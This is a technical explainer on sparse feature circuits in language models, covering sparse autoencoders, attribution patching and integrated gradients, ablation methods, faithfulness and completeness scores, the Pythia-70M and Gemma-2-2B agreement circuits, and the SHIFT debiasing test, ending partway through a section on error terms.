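# Testing sparse feature circuits in language models: benchmarks, rival methods and fair measures of faithfulness

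## Circuits, sparse features and the scores a circuit receives

A sparse feature circuit is a small graph that researchers propose to explain how a language model performs one narrow task, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Its nodes are patterns in the model's internal activity that a second, much simpler network has learned to detect. Its edges show which patterns influence which. Sparse feature circuits belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In this field, a circuit is any subgraph of a model's computation proposed to explain one behaviour, and its nodes can be whole layers, parts of layers, single neurons or learned features.

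Such a graph can look convincing and still be wrong. A model has far more parts than a person can inspect, so a program usually selects the nodes, and the model may not rely on those nodes even if their labels are readable. The standard check is to disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the task performance remains. The result depends on what counts as a node and what it means to disable one.

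### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this field are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector begins the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions: in "The keys on the cabinet", it can carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase, where the model has to predict a verb. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, then transforms each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer $i$ is

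$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \mathrm{attn}_i + \mathrm{mlp}_i .$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine how likely each token is to come next.

The input to each part of the model is the sum of what all earlier parts have written to the stream, so it is natural to draw the model as a graph with an edge from each part to every later one.

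The word "neuron" has referred to two different things in the feed-forward layer. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix that maps it into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each number there, and multiplies the result by another matrix that returns it to the width of the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call the numbers before the final multiplication MLP activations and the vector after it the MLP output. The nonlinear function acts on each MLP activation separately, so rotating the axes of the larger space would change what the layer computes. Researchers call these axes a privileged basis. The axes of the MLP output and the residual stream are not privileged in the same way.

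### From neurons to features

Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are hard to describe briefly. A neuron may respond strongly to several things that have no evident connection, a property known as polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If each concept occurs rarely, a model can represent every concept with its own direction and have only occasional interference. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this is still a hypothesis about large models. Neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them for each concept to have its own.

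If superposition is right, the thing to look for is a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a set. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder maps an activation vector $x$ to a longer list of coefficients, $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by a direction from the dictionary and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

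$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and it pushes most of them to zero. A count of the nonzero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient training could not use it. The directions have a fixed length because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every direction to match, without making the coefficients any sparser.

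The reconstruction is never perfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore write the activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $v_i$ is a feature, meaning one direction in the dictionary, and the coefficient $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input. The vector $b$ is constant, and the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For example, suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with $b = 0$. Given the activation $(1.3, 1.6)$, an SAE might use only the last direction, with a coefficient of 2. The reconstruction is then $(1.2, 1.6)$ and the error is $(0.1, 0)$.

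The error term makes the two sides of the equation equal by construction, so replacing $x$ with the right-hand side in the running model does not change the model's output. An experimenter can then read or overwrite each coefficient and the error term as parts of the model's computation. The nodes of a sparse feature circuit are these coefficients and, in most versions, the error terms.

A transcoder has a sparse middle layer like an SAE's, but it learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore describe how the layer transforms a vector, not just a single vector.

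### The effect of a single node

To find out which nodes matter for a task, researchers compare two inputs that differ only in the respect they care about. For agreement, the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet" and its partner "The key on the cabinet". The literature calls the partner the patch, corrupted or counterfactual input. A metric $m$ turns the model's output into one number, for instance the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in the metric when the model runs on the clean input but $a$ takes the value it has on the other one:

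$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The "do" notation, from the theory of causality, marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets a node's value by hand and the model recomputes everything downstream. If the metric is 4.0 on the clean sentence and 2.5 after the swap, the indirect effect is −1.5, and the node evidently carries some of the information about number. If the sentence has no natural partner, the experimenter can set the node to zero instead.

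Measuring this exactly takes a forward pass through the model for every node, which is hopeless for a dictionary with tens of thousands of features in each layer. Attribution patching replaces the measurement with an estimate. Treat the metric as a function of the node's value and expand it around the clean value, keeping only the linear term:

$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) \approx m(a_{\text{clean}}) + \nabla_a m \big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

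Subtract $m(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides and the left becomes the indirect effect. The estimate is therefore the gradient at the clean value times the difference between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m \big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes supply the values on the two inputs, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all nodes at once.

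Attribution patching can misjudge a node's effect because it approximates the metric with a straight line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a function that shows the problem, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose a node has the value 2 on the clean input and 0 on the other, and the metric is $f$. The true effect of swapping the clean value for the other is $f(0) - f(2) = -1$. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so attribution patching returns 0 and the node looks irrelevant, even though it controls the whole outcome. If the two inputs are exchanged, the method overestimates the effect. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is $1 \times 2 = 2$, while the true effect is 1.

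Integrated gradients (IG), the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over the whole path between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}} \right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}),$$

with $N$ evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the example, take the gradient at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. It is 1, 1, 0 and 0, which averages to 0.5, and $0.5 \times (0 - 2) = -1$. This is the right answer, and for a single node it is no accident: with enough steps the average gradient times the distance has to equal the change in the function.

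That guarantee weakens when a program moves several nodes along the path together to save time. The scores still add up to the joint effect, but each score may not match that node's own effect. Suppose the metric is the smaller of two node values, which are 1 and 3 on the clean input and both 0 on the other input. Setting either node to 0 changes the metric from 1 to 0, so each has an indirect effect of −1. Along the joint path, the first node is always the smaller one, so IG assigns it the entire −1 and assigns 0 to the second node, although a circuit that kept the first and zeroed the second would fail.

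IG also takes more compute. Marks and colleagues use ten steps. Because changing an early node alters the later ones, they have to treat nodes that depend on each other separately, so the compute needed grows with the depth of the model. RelP, a newer alternative, needs only one backward pass, through a version of the model with its nonlinear operations linearised.

### The same estimate for edges

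An edge needs a slightly different intervention, since the aim is to change what one node $v$ receives from another node $u$ while every other node goes on receiving the original. When nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers this is easy. The input to $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so corrupting one edge changes that sum by $z'_u - z_u$, the difference between the outputs of $u$ on the two inputs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$:

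$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v m .$$

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a complete procedure that scores every edge, averages the scores over many pairs of inputs, sorts them by absolute value and keeps the top $k$. They also note that it cannot work with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a popular general-purpose metric that measures how far the altered model's output distribution lies from the original one. On the unaltered clean run this divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge scores zero.

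*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with an average. The method blends the token embeddings of the two inputs, moving from one to the other in steps (five in the paper), and takes the gradient at each blend. Because the blending happens at the start of the model, one set of passes is enough to score every edge, whatever the model's depth. EAP-IG also works with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because a blended input is not at the divergence's minimum, where the gradient is zero.

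A nonlinear step separates two SAE features, so the estimate needs a further factor for how strongly the downstream feature responds to the upstream one. In general, this factor is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output of a function with respect to each of its inputs. Marks and colleagues multiply the gradient of the metric with respect to the downstream node by the Jacobian from upstream to downstream and by the change in the upstream node. For an edge from the residual stream in one layer to the residual stream in the next, they subtract the influence that passes through attention or the feed-forward layer in between, because other edges already represent it.

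### Three ways to switch a node off

Each of these scores is an estimate for a single node or edge. Testing the finished circuit involves a real intervention that overwrites nearly the whole model at once. Ablation is the general term for this overwriting, and three versions are in use.

Zero ablation sets a node to 0. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that 0 is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the model may rely on a node's average value as a constant, so setting the node to 0 can break the model even when the node has nothing to do with the task.

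Mean ablation replaces a node's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes what varies across the set and preserves what stays the same, so the choice of set determines what counts as task information. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". One name occurs twice in all of their sentences, so an average over those sentences would have preserved this clue. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

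Resample ablation takes the node's value from another input, in the tests of Hanna and colleagues the corrupted partner of the same sentence. With $i_e = 1$ for edges inside the circuit and $i_e = 0$ for the rest, each node $v$ receives

$$\sum_{e = (u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u .$$

If the circuit contains every edge, this is the ordinary clean run, and if it contains none, it is the run on the corrupted input. Resampling thus replaces the original information outside the circuit with evidence for the wrong verb, whereas mean ablation over a balanced set would leave everything outside the circuit roughly neutral.

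### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Write $m(M)$ for the average metric of the full model over a set of test inputs, $m(C)$ for the average when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the average when everything is. Faithfulness, in the form that Marks and colleagues use, is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Completeness is the same fraction for the circuit's complement, that is, for the model with the circuit ablated and all the rest running:

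$$\frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The completeness score confuses people because a low score is good.

In an invented example, the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3 and the complement alone 1.2. Faithfulness is $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.80$, and completeness is $(1.2 - 0.5)/3.5 = 0.20$. The circuit recovers four fifths of the performance that depends on the particular input, and the rest of the model recovers one fifth without it.

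Either fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some parts of a model make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can outscore the full model. Faithfulness also depends on the baseline. Hanna and colleagues use the same fraction but replace $m(\varnothing)$ with the model's score on corrupted inputs. If that score were −4.0, a circuit that scored 3.3 under resampling would have a faithfulness of $7.3/8.0$, or 0.91.

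Wang and colleagues explain why a circuit that can do the task alone should also be tested for completeness. They describe a model with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which suffices for the task. $C_1$ is perfectly faithful but only half of the explanation. When it is ablated, $C_2$ still performs the task, so the completeness score of $C_1$ is 1, the worst value in this setting.

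Their own criterion is stricter than the fraction above. They write $F$ for the average metric and require, for every subset $K$ of the circuit, that

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

be small: the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. With $K$ empty this is a test of faithfulness, and with $K = C$ it compares the complement with the fully ablated model, which is what the completeness fraction does. The subsets in between can expose things that both of these miss. Imagine a circuit with two steps, $A$ and then $B$, in a model that also has a backup for $B$ which needs the output of $A$. The circuit alone works. The complement alone fails, since the backup gets nothing from $A$. Both fractions are perfect, and the backup goes unnoticed until somebody removes $B$ by itself. The difficulty is the number of subsets, about 67 million for a circuit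 of 26 nodes, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Most later work has settled for the single comparison with the complement.

"Completeness" has other meanings in related work. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the property that attributions add up to the total change in the output. Barez and colleagues use it for the share of a behaviour that the identified parts account for, where high is good.

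Minimality guards against padding. A circuit is minimal if each of its nodes $v$ makes a clear difference in at least one condition, that is, if there is some set $K$ of other circuit nodes for which

$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. In the circuit that contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing one node of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is running. With $C_2$ out of the way, the same removal destroys the behaviour, so the node has earned its place.

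Checking every node like this is laborious, so most experiments look at size instead. They need to account for size because the full model counts as a circuit with a faithfulness of exactly 1 and a completeness of exactly 0, yet it explains nothing. Researchers therefore lower the selection threshold step by step, score the circuit at each size and plot faithfulness and completeness against size. A method does better if its circuits approach a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 with fewer nodes. Hanna and colleagues, who count edges, aimed for at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges, which is roughly 325 to 650 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

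The horizontal axis of such a plot, which counts nodes, needs as much scrutiny as the vertical one. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron or feature at two token positions as two nodes. Marks and colleagues do the same for sentences built from a template, but on free text they add up a feature's effects over all positions and count the feature once. An error term also counts as one node, though it is an entire vector. A circuit of 50 features and 50 error terms is therefore plotted at the same size as a circuit of 100 neurons, but in a model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, it preserves 25,650 numbers from the original computation rather than 100.

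## Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M: the original test of sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024 and tested them mainly on subject-verb agreement. Their first model was Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters and six layers. The 2025 ICLR conference version of their paper added Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. Agreement is a convenient task because the right answer is unambiguous and can be reversed by changing one noun from singular to plural. Later studies have reused the same sentences to compare other methods, so the choices made in designing the sentences affect those comparisons too.

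### From activations to a graph

The residual stream of Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs: one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and one for the token embeddings. Each SAE has 64 × 512 = 32,768 features, so there are about 620,000 candidate features at every token position. Roughly 1,900 of these are active per token, based on the sum of the averages for the individual SAEs. For Gemma-2-2B, they used SAEs with 16,384 features each from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and left out the embeddings.

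The method starts by running the model with each activation rewritten as a sum of features, a constant and an error term. The error is the activation minus its reconstruction from the features and the constant. Marks and colleagues hold this error fixed when they differentiate with respect to a feature. Otherwise, a small change in a feature's coefficient would change the reconstruction and the error by opposite amounts, leaving the sum unchanged and giving every feature a gradient of exactly zero. Holding the error fixed would disturb the gradients of earlier layers, so they copy the gradient at the rewritten activation straight back to the original one.

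With the model in this form, Marks and colleagues recorded every coefficient and error term on both sentences of a pair and estimated each node's indirect effect using integrated gradients with ten steps. They also tested attribution patching, an estimate that needs less computation, against exact interventions on 30 inputs. It was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP and the early residual stream. The likely cause is the flat-gradient problem that Sundararajan and colleagues described, which affects early nodes more because they influence the output through every later nonlinear step. Integrated gradients came much closer to the exact effects.

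Marks and colleagues then average the estimates for each node over all examples and keep the node if the absolute value of the average exceeds a threshold $T_N$. Because they take the absolute value after averaging, a node that helps on half of the examples and hurts equally on the other half averages zero and is dropped. They treat token positions separately only for sentences built from a template, since in free text the same position plays a different role in each passage.

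Edges connect the nodes that remain. The weight of an edge from $u$ to $d$ is the change in the metric when $d$ takes the value it would have if $u$ came from the other sentence, while every node between the two keeps its clean value. With $B$ for the set of nodes in between, the estimate is

$$\nabla_d m \big|_{d_{\text{clean}}} \cdot \nabla_{u,\,\mathrm{stop}(B)}\, d \big|_{u_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}),$$

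where "stop" means that the derivative treats the nodes in $B$ as constants. Suppose that raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 0.5 directly. It also raises an intermediate node by 2, and each unit of that node raises $d$ by 0.3. The total derivative is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, but the edge from $u$ to $d$ gets only the 0.5, because the edges through the intermediate node already account for the rest. If the swap changes $u$ by −2 and the metric rises by 0.8 for each unit of $d$, the weight of the edge is 0.8 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.8.

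If $d$ is an error term, it consists of 512 numbers, and computing its derivatives one by one would take 512 backward passes. The researchers instead multiply the error term by the gradient of the metric first, which gives a single number that one further pass can differentiate.

A second threshold, $T_E$, removes weak edges. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, the researchers set $T_N$ to 0.1 and $T_E$ to 0.01. The edge weights are less trustworthy than the node effects because they are computed from the gradient at the clean values alone, the approximation that did badly in the early layers, and because the faithfulness test does not check them. The test ablates only nodes, so a circuit with the right nodes would receive the same score even if its edges were wrong.

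### The four agreement tasks

The sentences come from a collection that Finlayson and colleagues published in 2021. Marks and colleagues kept its nouns and sentence structures but used only verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token in Pythia, so that the model's choice between them depends on just two probabilities. The two sentences in each pair differ only in whether the noun that the verb must agree with is singular or plural.

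| Task | Clean input | Partner | Right verb (clean / partner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

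In the last two tasks, another noun comes between the subject and its verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "do" instead of the correct "does".

The metric is the log probability of the verb that fits the partner minus the log probability of the verb that fits the clean input, so it is negative when the model is right. The sign cancels in the faithfulness fraction. Marks and colleagues typically used 100 pairs to find a circuit and a separate set to score it.

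Marks et al. score a circuit by mean-ablating every node outside it, using a separate average for each token position. For instance, a feature at the subject's position is set to its average over all the subjects in the dataset. This preserves the structure of the sentence, such as a noun followed by a relative clause.

Scoring circuits on new sentences created a difficulty. Nodes in the early layers tend to respond to specific words, so a circuit found on sentences about girls and boys will contain early features for those words but need not contain one for "doctors". If the test sentences are about doctors, the circuit fails at the first step, however good the rest of it is. Marks and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, counting from 0, which leaves out the first third of the model. In Gemma-2-2B they also ignored the first third of the circuit.

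This is a sensible fix, but it narrows the claim. The score shows whether the later part of a circuit can determine the verb form when the early layers are working normally, but not whether the circuit explains how the model detects that a noun is plural.

### 100 features against 1,500 neurons

Marks and colleagues compared their feature circuits with neuron circuits, which they found by the same procedure but without dictionaries or error terms. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance, averaged over the four tasks. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The gap was wider in Gemma-2-2B, with about 500 nodes for feature circuits and 50,000 for neuron circuits.

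The comparison between feature circuits and neuron circuits needs two qualifications. The feature circuits include error terms, which are whole vectors, and faithfulness drops when the researchers remove them, most of all in the residual stream. The "neurons" are the coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. These axes are not privileged, and Arora and colleagues later argued that this makes them a weak baseline.

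Sparsity alone probably also explains some of the difference. A token activates about 1,900 features in Pythia-70M, while nearly all of the almost 10,000 coordinates in the same activations are nonzero. Information that sits in a few features is spread over many coordinates, so counting nodes will favour the features regardless of which nodes are easier to understand. A defender of SAEs could fairly reply that the dictionaries are meant to concentrate information in this way.

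The completeness curves show how well the model performs when the nodes in a feature or neuron circuit are ablated and the rest of the model is left intact. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, whereas the same effect took hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. Because every error term stayed in place, this result is harder to attribute to the error terms than the faithfulness result is. It shows that the behaviour depends on a few features, but not that a few features explain it. A mechanism is usually easier to break than to keep working on its own. For example, removing the features that favour plural verbs in the last layers could stop the model from choosing the correct verb, even though it needs many other features to detect that the subject is plural.

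Smaller circuits are only useful if people can interpret their nodes, so Marks and colleagues also asked human raters to judge individual features and neurons from Pythia-70M. For each one, a rater saw the tokens that activated it most strongly, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated, and example passages. The rater then wrote a description of the feature or neuron and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100.

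| Sample | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Top 30 for a classifier of biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Raters scored features higher than neurons in every sample, and they scored the features that mattered for a task higher than random ones. But the raters came from the Slack channel of ARENA, a community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have varied more. The raters also tended to describe features by subject matter, such as politics, and to miss grammatical patterns such as plural nouns, which may be one reason the agreement features scored lower than the biography features. The scores measure only how clear a feature seemed to the rater, and nobody used the written descriptions to predict when the feature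 would be active on new text.

### The circuit for agreement across a relative clause

The in-progress sentence "The girls that the assistants hate" should continue with a plural verb. Marks and colleagues drew a circuit for this task with 86 nodes (69 features and 17 error terms) and labelled the features by hand. In the version on their conference slides, every node is at the word "girls", "that" or "hate".

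The largest group, with 48 features and 8 error terms, detects whether the subject is singular or plural. Features at the embedding layer respond to particular words, such as "boy", "woman" and "mother". Features in the MLPs respond to "athletes" or "doctors". Features in the residual stream are more general and respond to plural nouns, plural professions or plural nouns for living things.

At the word "that", 5 features and 4 error terms in layers 2 and 3 mark the start of the phrase between the subject and its verb. Some respond to relative pronouns, others to both prepositions and relative pronouns, and others to any token that follows a plural noun.

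The last group, 16 features and 5 error terms, is at "hate", mostly in the attention outputs and residual stream of layers 4 and 5. Attention has already moved the grammatical number of "girls" to this position. One feature responds to the end of a plural noun phrase and raises the probability of plural verbs. Others raise the probability of plural or singular verb forms more directly.

Marks and colleagues describe two routes through this graph. In the first, features that detect the subject's number promote matching verbs wherever they occur. In the second, the model uses the clause-boundary features to move information about the subject's number to the position where it is needed. Gemma-2-2B also has features that become active at a plural noun and stay active until the end of its phrase, so the number information remains available at each token in between.

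In both models, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85% of its features with this one. The models evidently process "that the assistants hate" and "near the cars" as much the same kind of interruption. The circuits for the two simpler tasks overlap less with this one.

All this is plausible and agrees with what a linguist might have guessed, but the faithfulness of the 86-node circuit is only 0.21. When everything else from layer 2 onward is ablated, the circuit recovers about a fifth of the performance that depends on the particular sentence. The circuit for Gemma-2-2B has 223 nodes and the same score. The researchers chose these sizes by raising the node threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate, while keeping faithfulness above 0.2.

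Fewer than 100 nodes account for most of the behaviour on average across four tasks, but they can account for far less on a single task. In practice, the circuit that people can read differs from the circuit that scores well. The two routes may well be real, but the faithfulness test supports them for only a fifth of the behaviour. Of the 86 nodes, 17 are error terms, which have no interpretation, and Marks and colleagues assigned those to groups by their position in the graph.

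The way the method picks nodes may be partly at fault. A threshold on individual effects ignores how nodes work together, so it can select several that do the same job and miss one that matters only in combination. A later interim report, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, replaces the threshold with a learned mask, which an optimiser adjusts for all the features at once. One of its circuits reaches a faithfulness of 95% with fewer than 20 features. The two results are not directly comparable, because the later project used a much larger model and placed SAEs only in the residual stream, at intervals. Still, its result suggests that the 0.21 comes more from the selection rule than from a trade-off between faithfulness and readability.

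Marks and colleagues also ran their procedure without choosing a task. They grouped passages from a large collection of text by what happens inside Pythia-70M when it predicts the next token, and computed a circuit for each of several thousand groups. One group consists of sequences that count upward, and its circuit uses several mechanisms for what looks like one behaviour. It combines general features for "the next item" with narrow ones that, for example, recognise a repeated pattern containing a 3 and copy the 3 forward, so that the model can continue with 4. The researchers call evaluating these groups and circuits an open problem, so most of the circuits they published have no faithfulness score.

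### SHIFT: testing a circuit by using it

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps someone change the model in a predictable way. Marks and colleagues tried this with SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). A person looks through the features in a classifier's circuit, picks out those that should be irrelevant to the task, and ablates them.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could fit it perfectly by sorting people by either profession or gender. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the two rules give different results on it.

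The classifier was linear. For Pythia-70M, it took the residual stream at the penultimate layer, averaged over all tokens in the biography. The language model stayed fixed. For Gemma-2-2B, many layers worked equally well on the training data, so the researchers used the balanced data to pick the layer whose classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement.

They then computed a circuit for the classifier's accuracy on the biased data, using zero ablation because biographies don't come in natural pairs. The Pythia circuit had 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature for "nurse" and "RN". For Gemma-2-2B, they removed 43 of 46 features. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same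 biased data with the removed features still ablated.

The table gives percentages on the balanced data. Accuracy for profession should be high. Accuracy for gender, which measures how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, should be close to 50. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for profession among the four groups.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
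|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
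| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck is a rival method that gives the classifier only a biography's similarity to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced data. The skylines use the same data only to choose which features or neurons to ablate, and they ablate as many as SHIFT does.

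After retraining, SHIFT nearly matches the oracle on both models, without having seen any male nurses or female professors. Random ablation has no effect, so the gain does not come from general damage to the model. Before retraining, SHIFT does about as well on Pythia-70M as the skyline that picks features using the balanced labels, and does better on its worst group, so the human judgements were evidently good. On Gemma-2-2B, ablation alone works less well and falls far behind the concept bottleneck, so much of the final result there depends on retraining.

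The comparison with neurons is less secure. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons, so they gave up on a human-guided version. They regard the neuron skyline as a generous substitute because it uses labels that SHIFT lacks. But it ablates only 55 or 43 neurons, and their agreement results suggest that a neuron contributes far less to a behaviour than a feature does. A skyline that ablated several hundred neurons would have been a stronger rival.

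SHIFT resembles a completeness test for one signal, since researchers ablate the gender features and check whether the classifier still depends on gender. It also tests the feature labels, which faithfulness never does, because the researchers had to predict what each feature contributed from its description. It doesn't test the edges, because it uses the circuit only as a list of features and would work equally well if every edge were wrong. It also doesn't show that the 67 features could perform the classification on their own.

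The task may also have been too easy. A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, groups the 55 ablated features in Pythia-70M by layer. Ten belong to the SAE on the embeddings, where a feature can reflect little beyond the identity of a single token. Ablating all 55 features gives an accuracy of 88.5% for profession and 76.0% for the worst group. Ablating only the ten embedding features gives 85.6% and 72.3%, while ablating only the other 45 gives 84% and 58.5%.

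The post then tries a method without SAEs, which deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trains a classifier on layer 1 of Pythia-70M. Its accuracy is 93.7% for profession and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, accuracy for profession falls to 86.5%. However, deleting the words requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas someone reading through a circuit might discover a problem that nobody suspected. Bias in Bios cannot test whether this happens in practice, because the researchers introduced the bias themselves. It also does not test whether SHIFT would work for a concept that no short list of words captures, such as the difference between a correct answer and a flattering one.

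*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) turns SHIFT into a general-purpose automatic score for SAEs, called Spurious Correlation Removal. A program selects the features, and a language model can replace the human judge. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin later audited this score and others from a widely used evaluation suite. The audit measured how much each score varies when the same SAE is retested with a different random seed, how well it matches the ground truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether it distinguishes earlier from later stages of training. Spurious Correlation Removal failed more than one of these checks at its standard settings, and Chanin advises against using it to evaluate SAEs.

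## What the autoencoder leaves out: circuits with and without error terms

The 17 error terms in the agreement circuit for Pythia-70M make it harder to explain what the circuit does. Each is a whole vector without a label, and it can carry information about the task that none of the features capture.

In their preprint, Marks and colleagues put the errors at 1–15% of the variance in the activations, though in their tables the SAEs explain between 83% and 99% of the variance, which puts the errors at 1–17%. Even an error this small can contain information the model needs. Suppose an activation has a variance of 99 along a direction for the topic of the text and 1 along a direction for grammatical number. An SAE that reconstructs the first direction perfectly and ignores the second explains 99% of the variance, yet everything the model needs to choose between "is" and "are" is in the error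 term. Training does little to prevent this, because an extra active feature for grammatical number would add to the sparsity penalty and improve the reconstruction only slightly.

### Why keep them at all?

Error terms keep the rewritten model identical to the original. Without them, the experimenter tests a circuit in a damaged model, and a low score could mean either that the circuit lacks important features or that the SAEs are poor. Error terms also show where an SAE falls short. Marks and colleagues noticed that a smaller share of the total effect went through the error terms when the SAEs were better, and suggested that this share could measure SAE quality.

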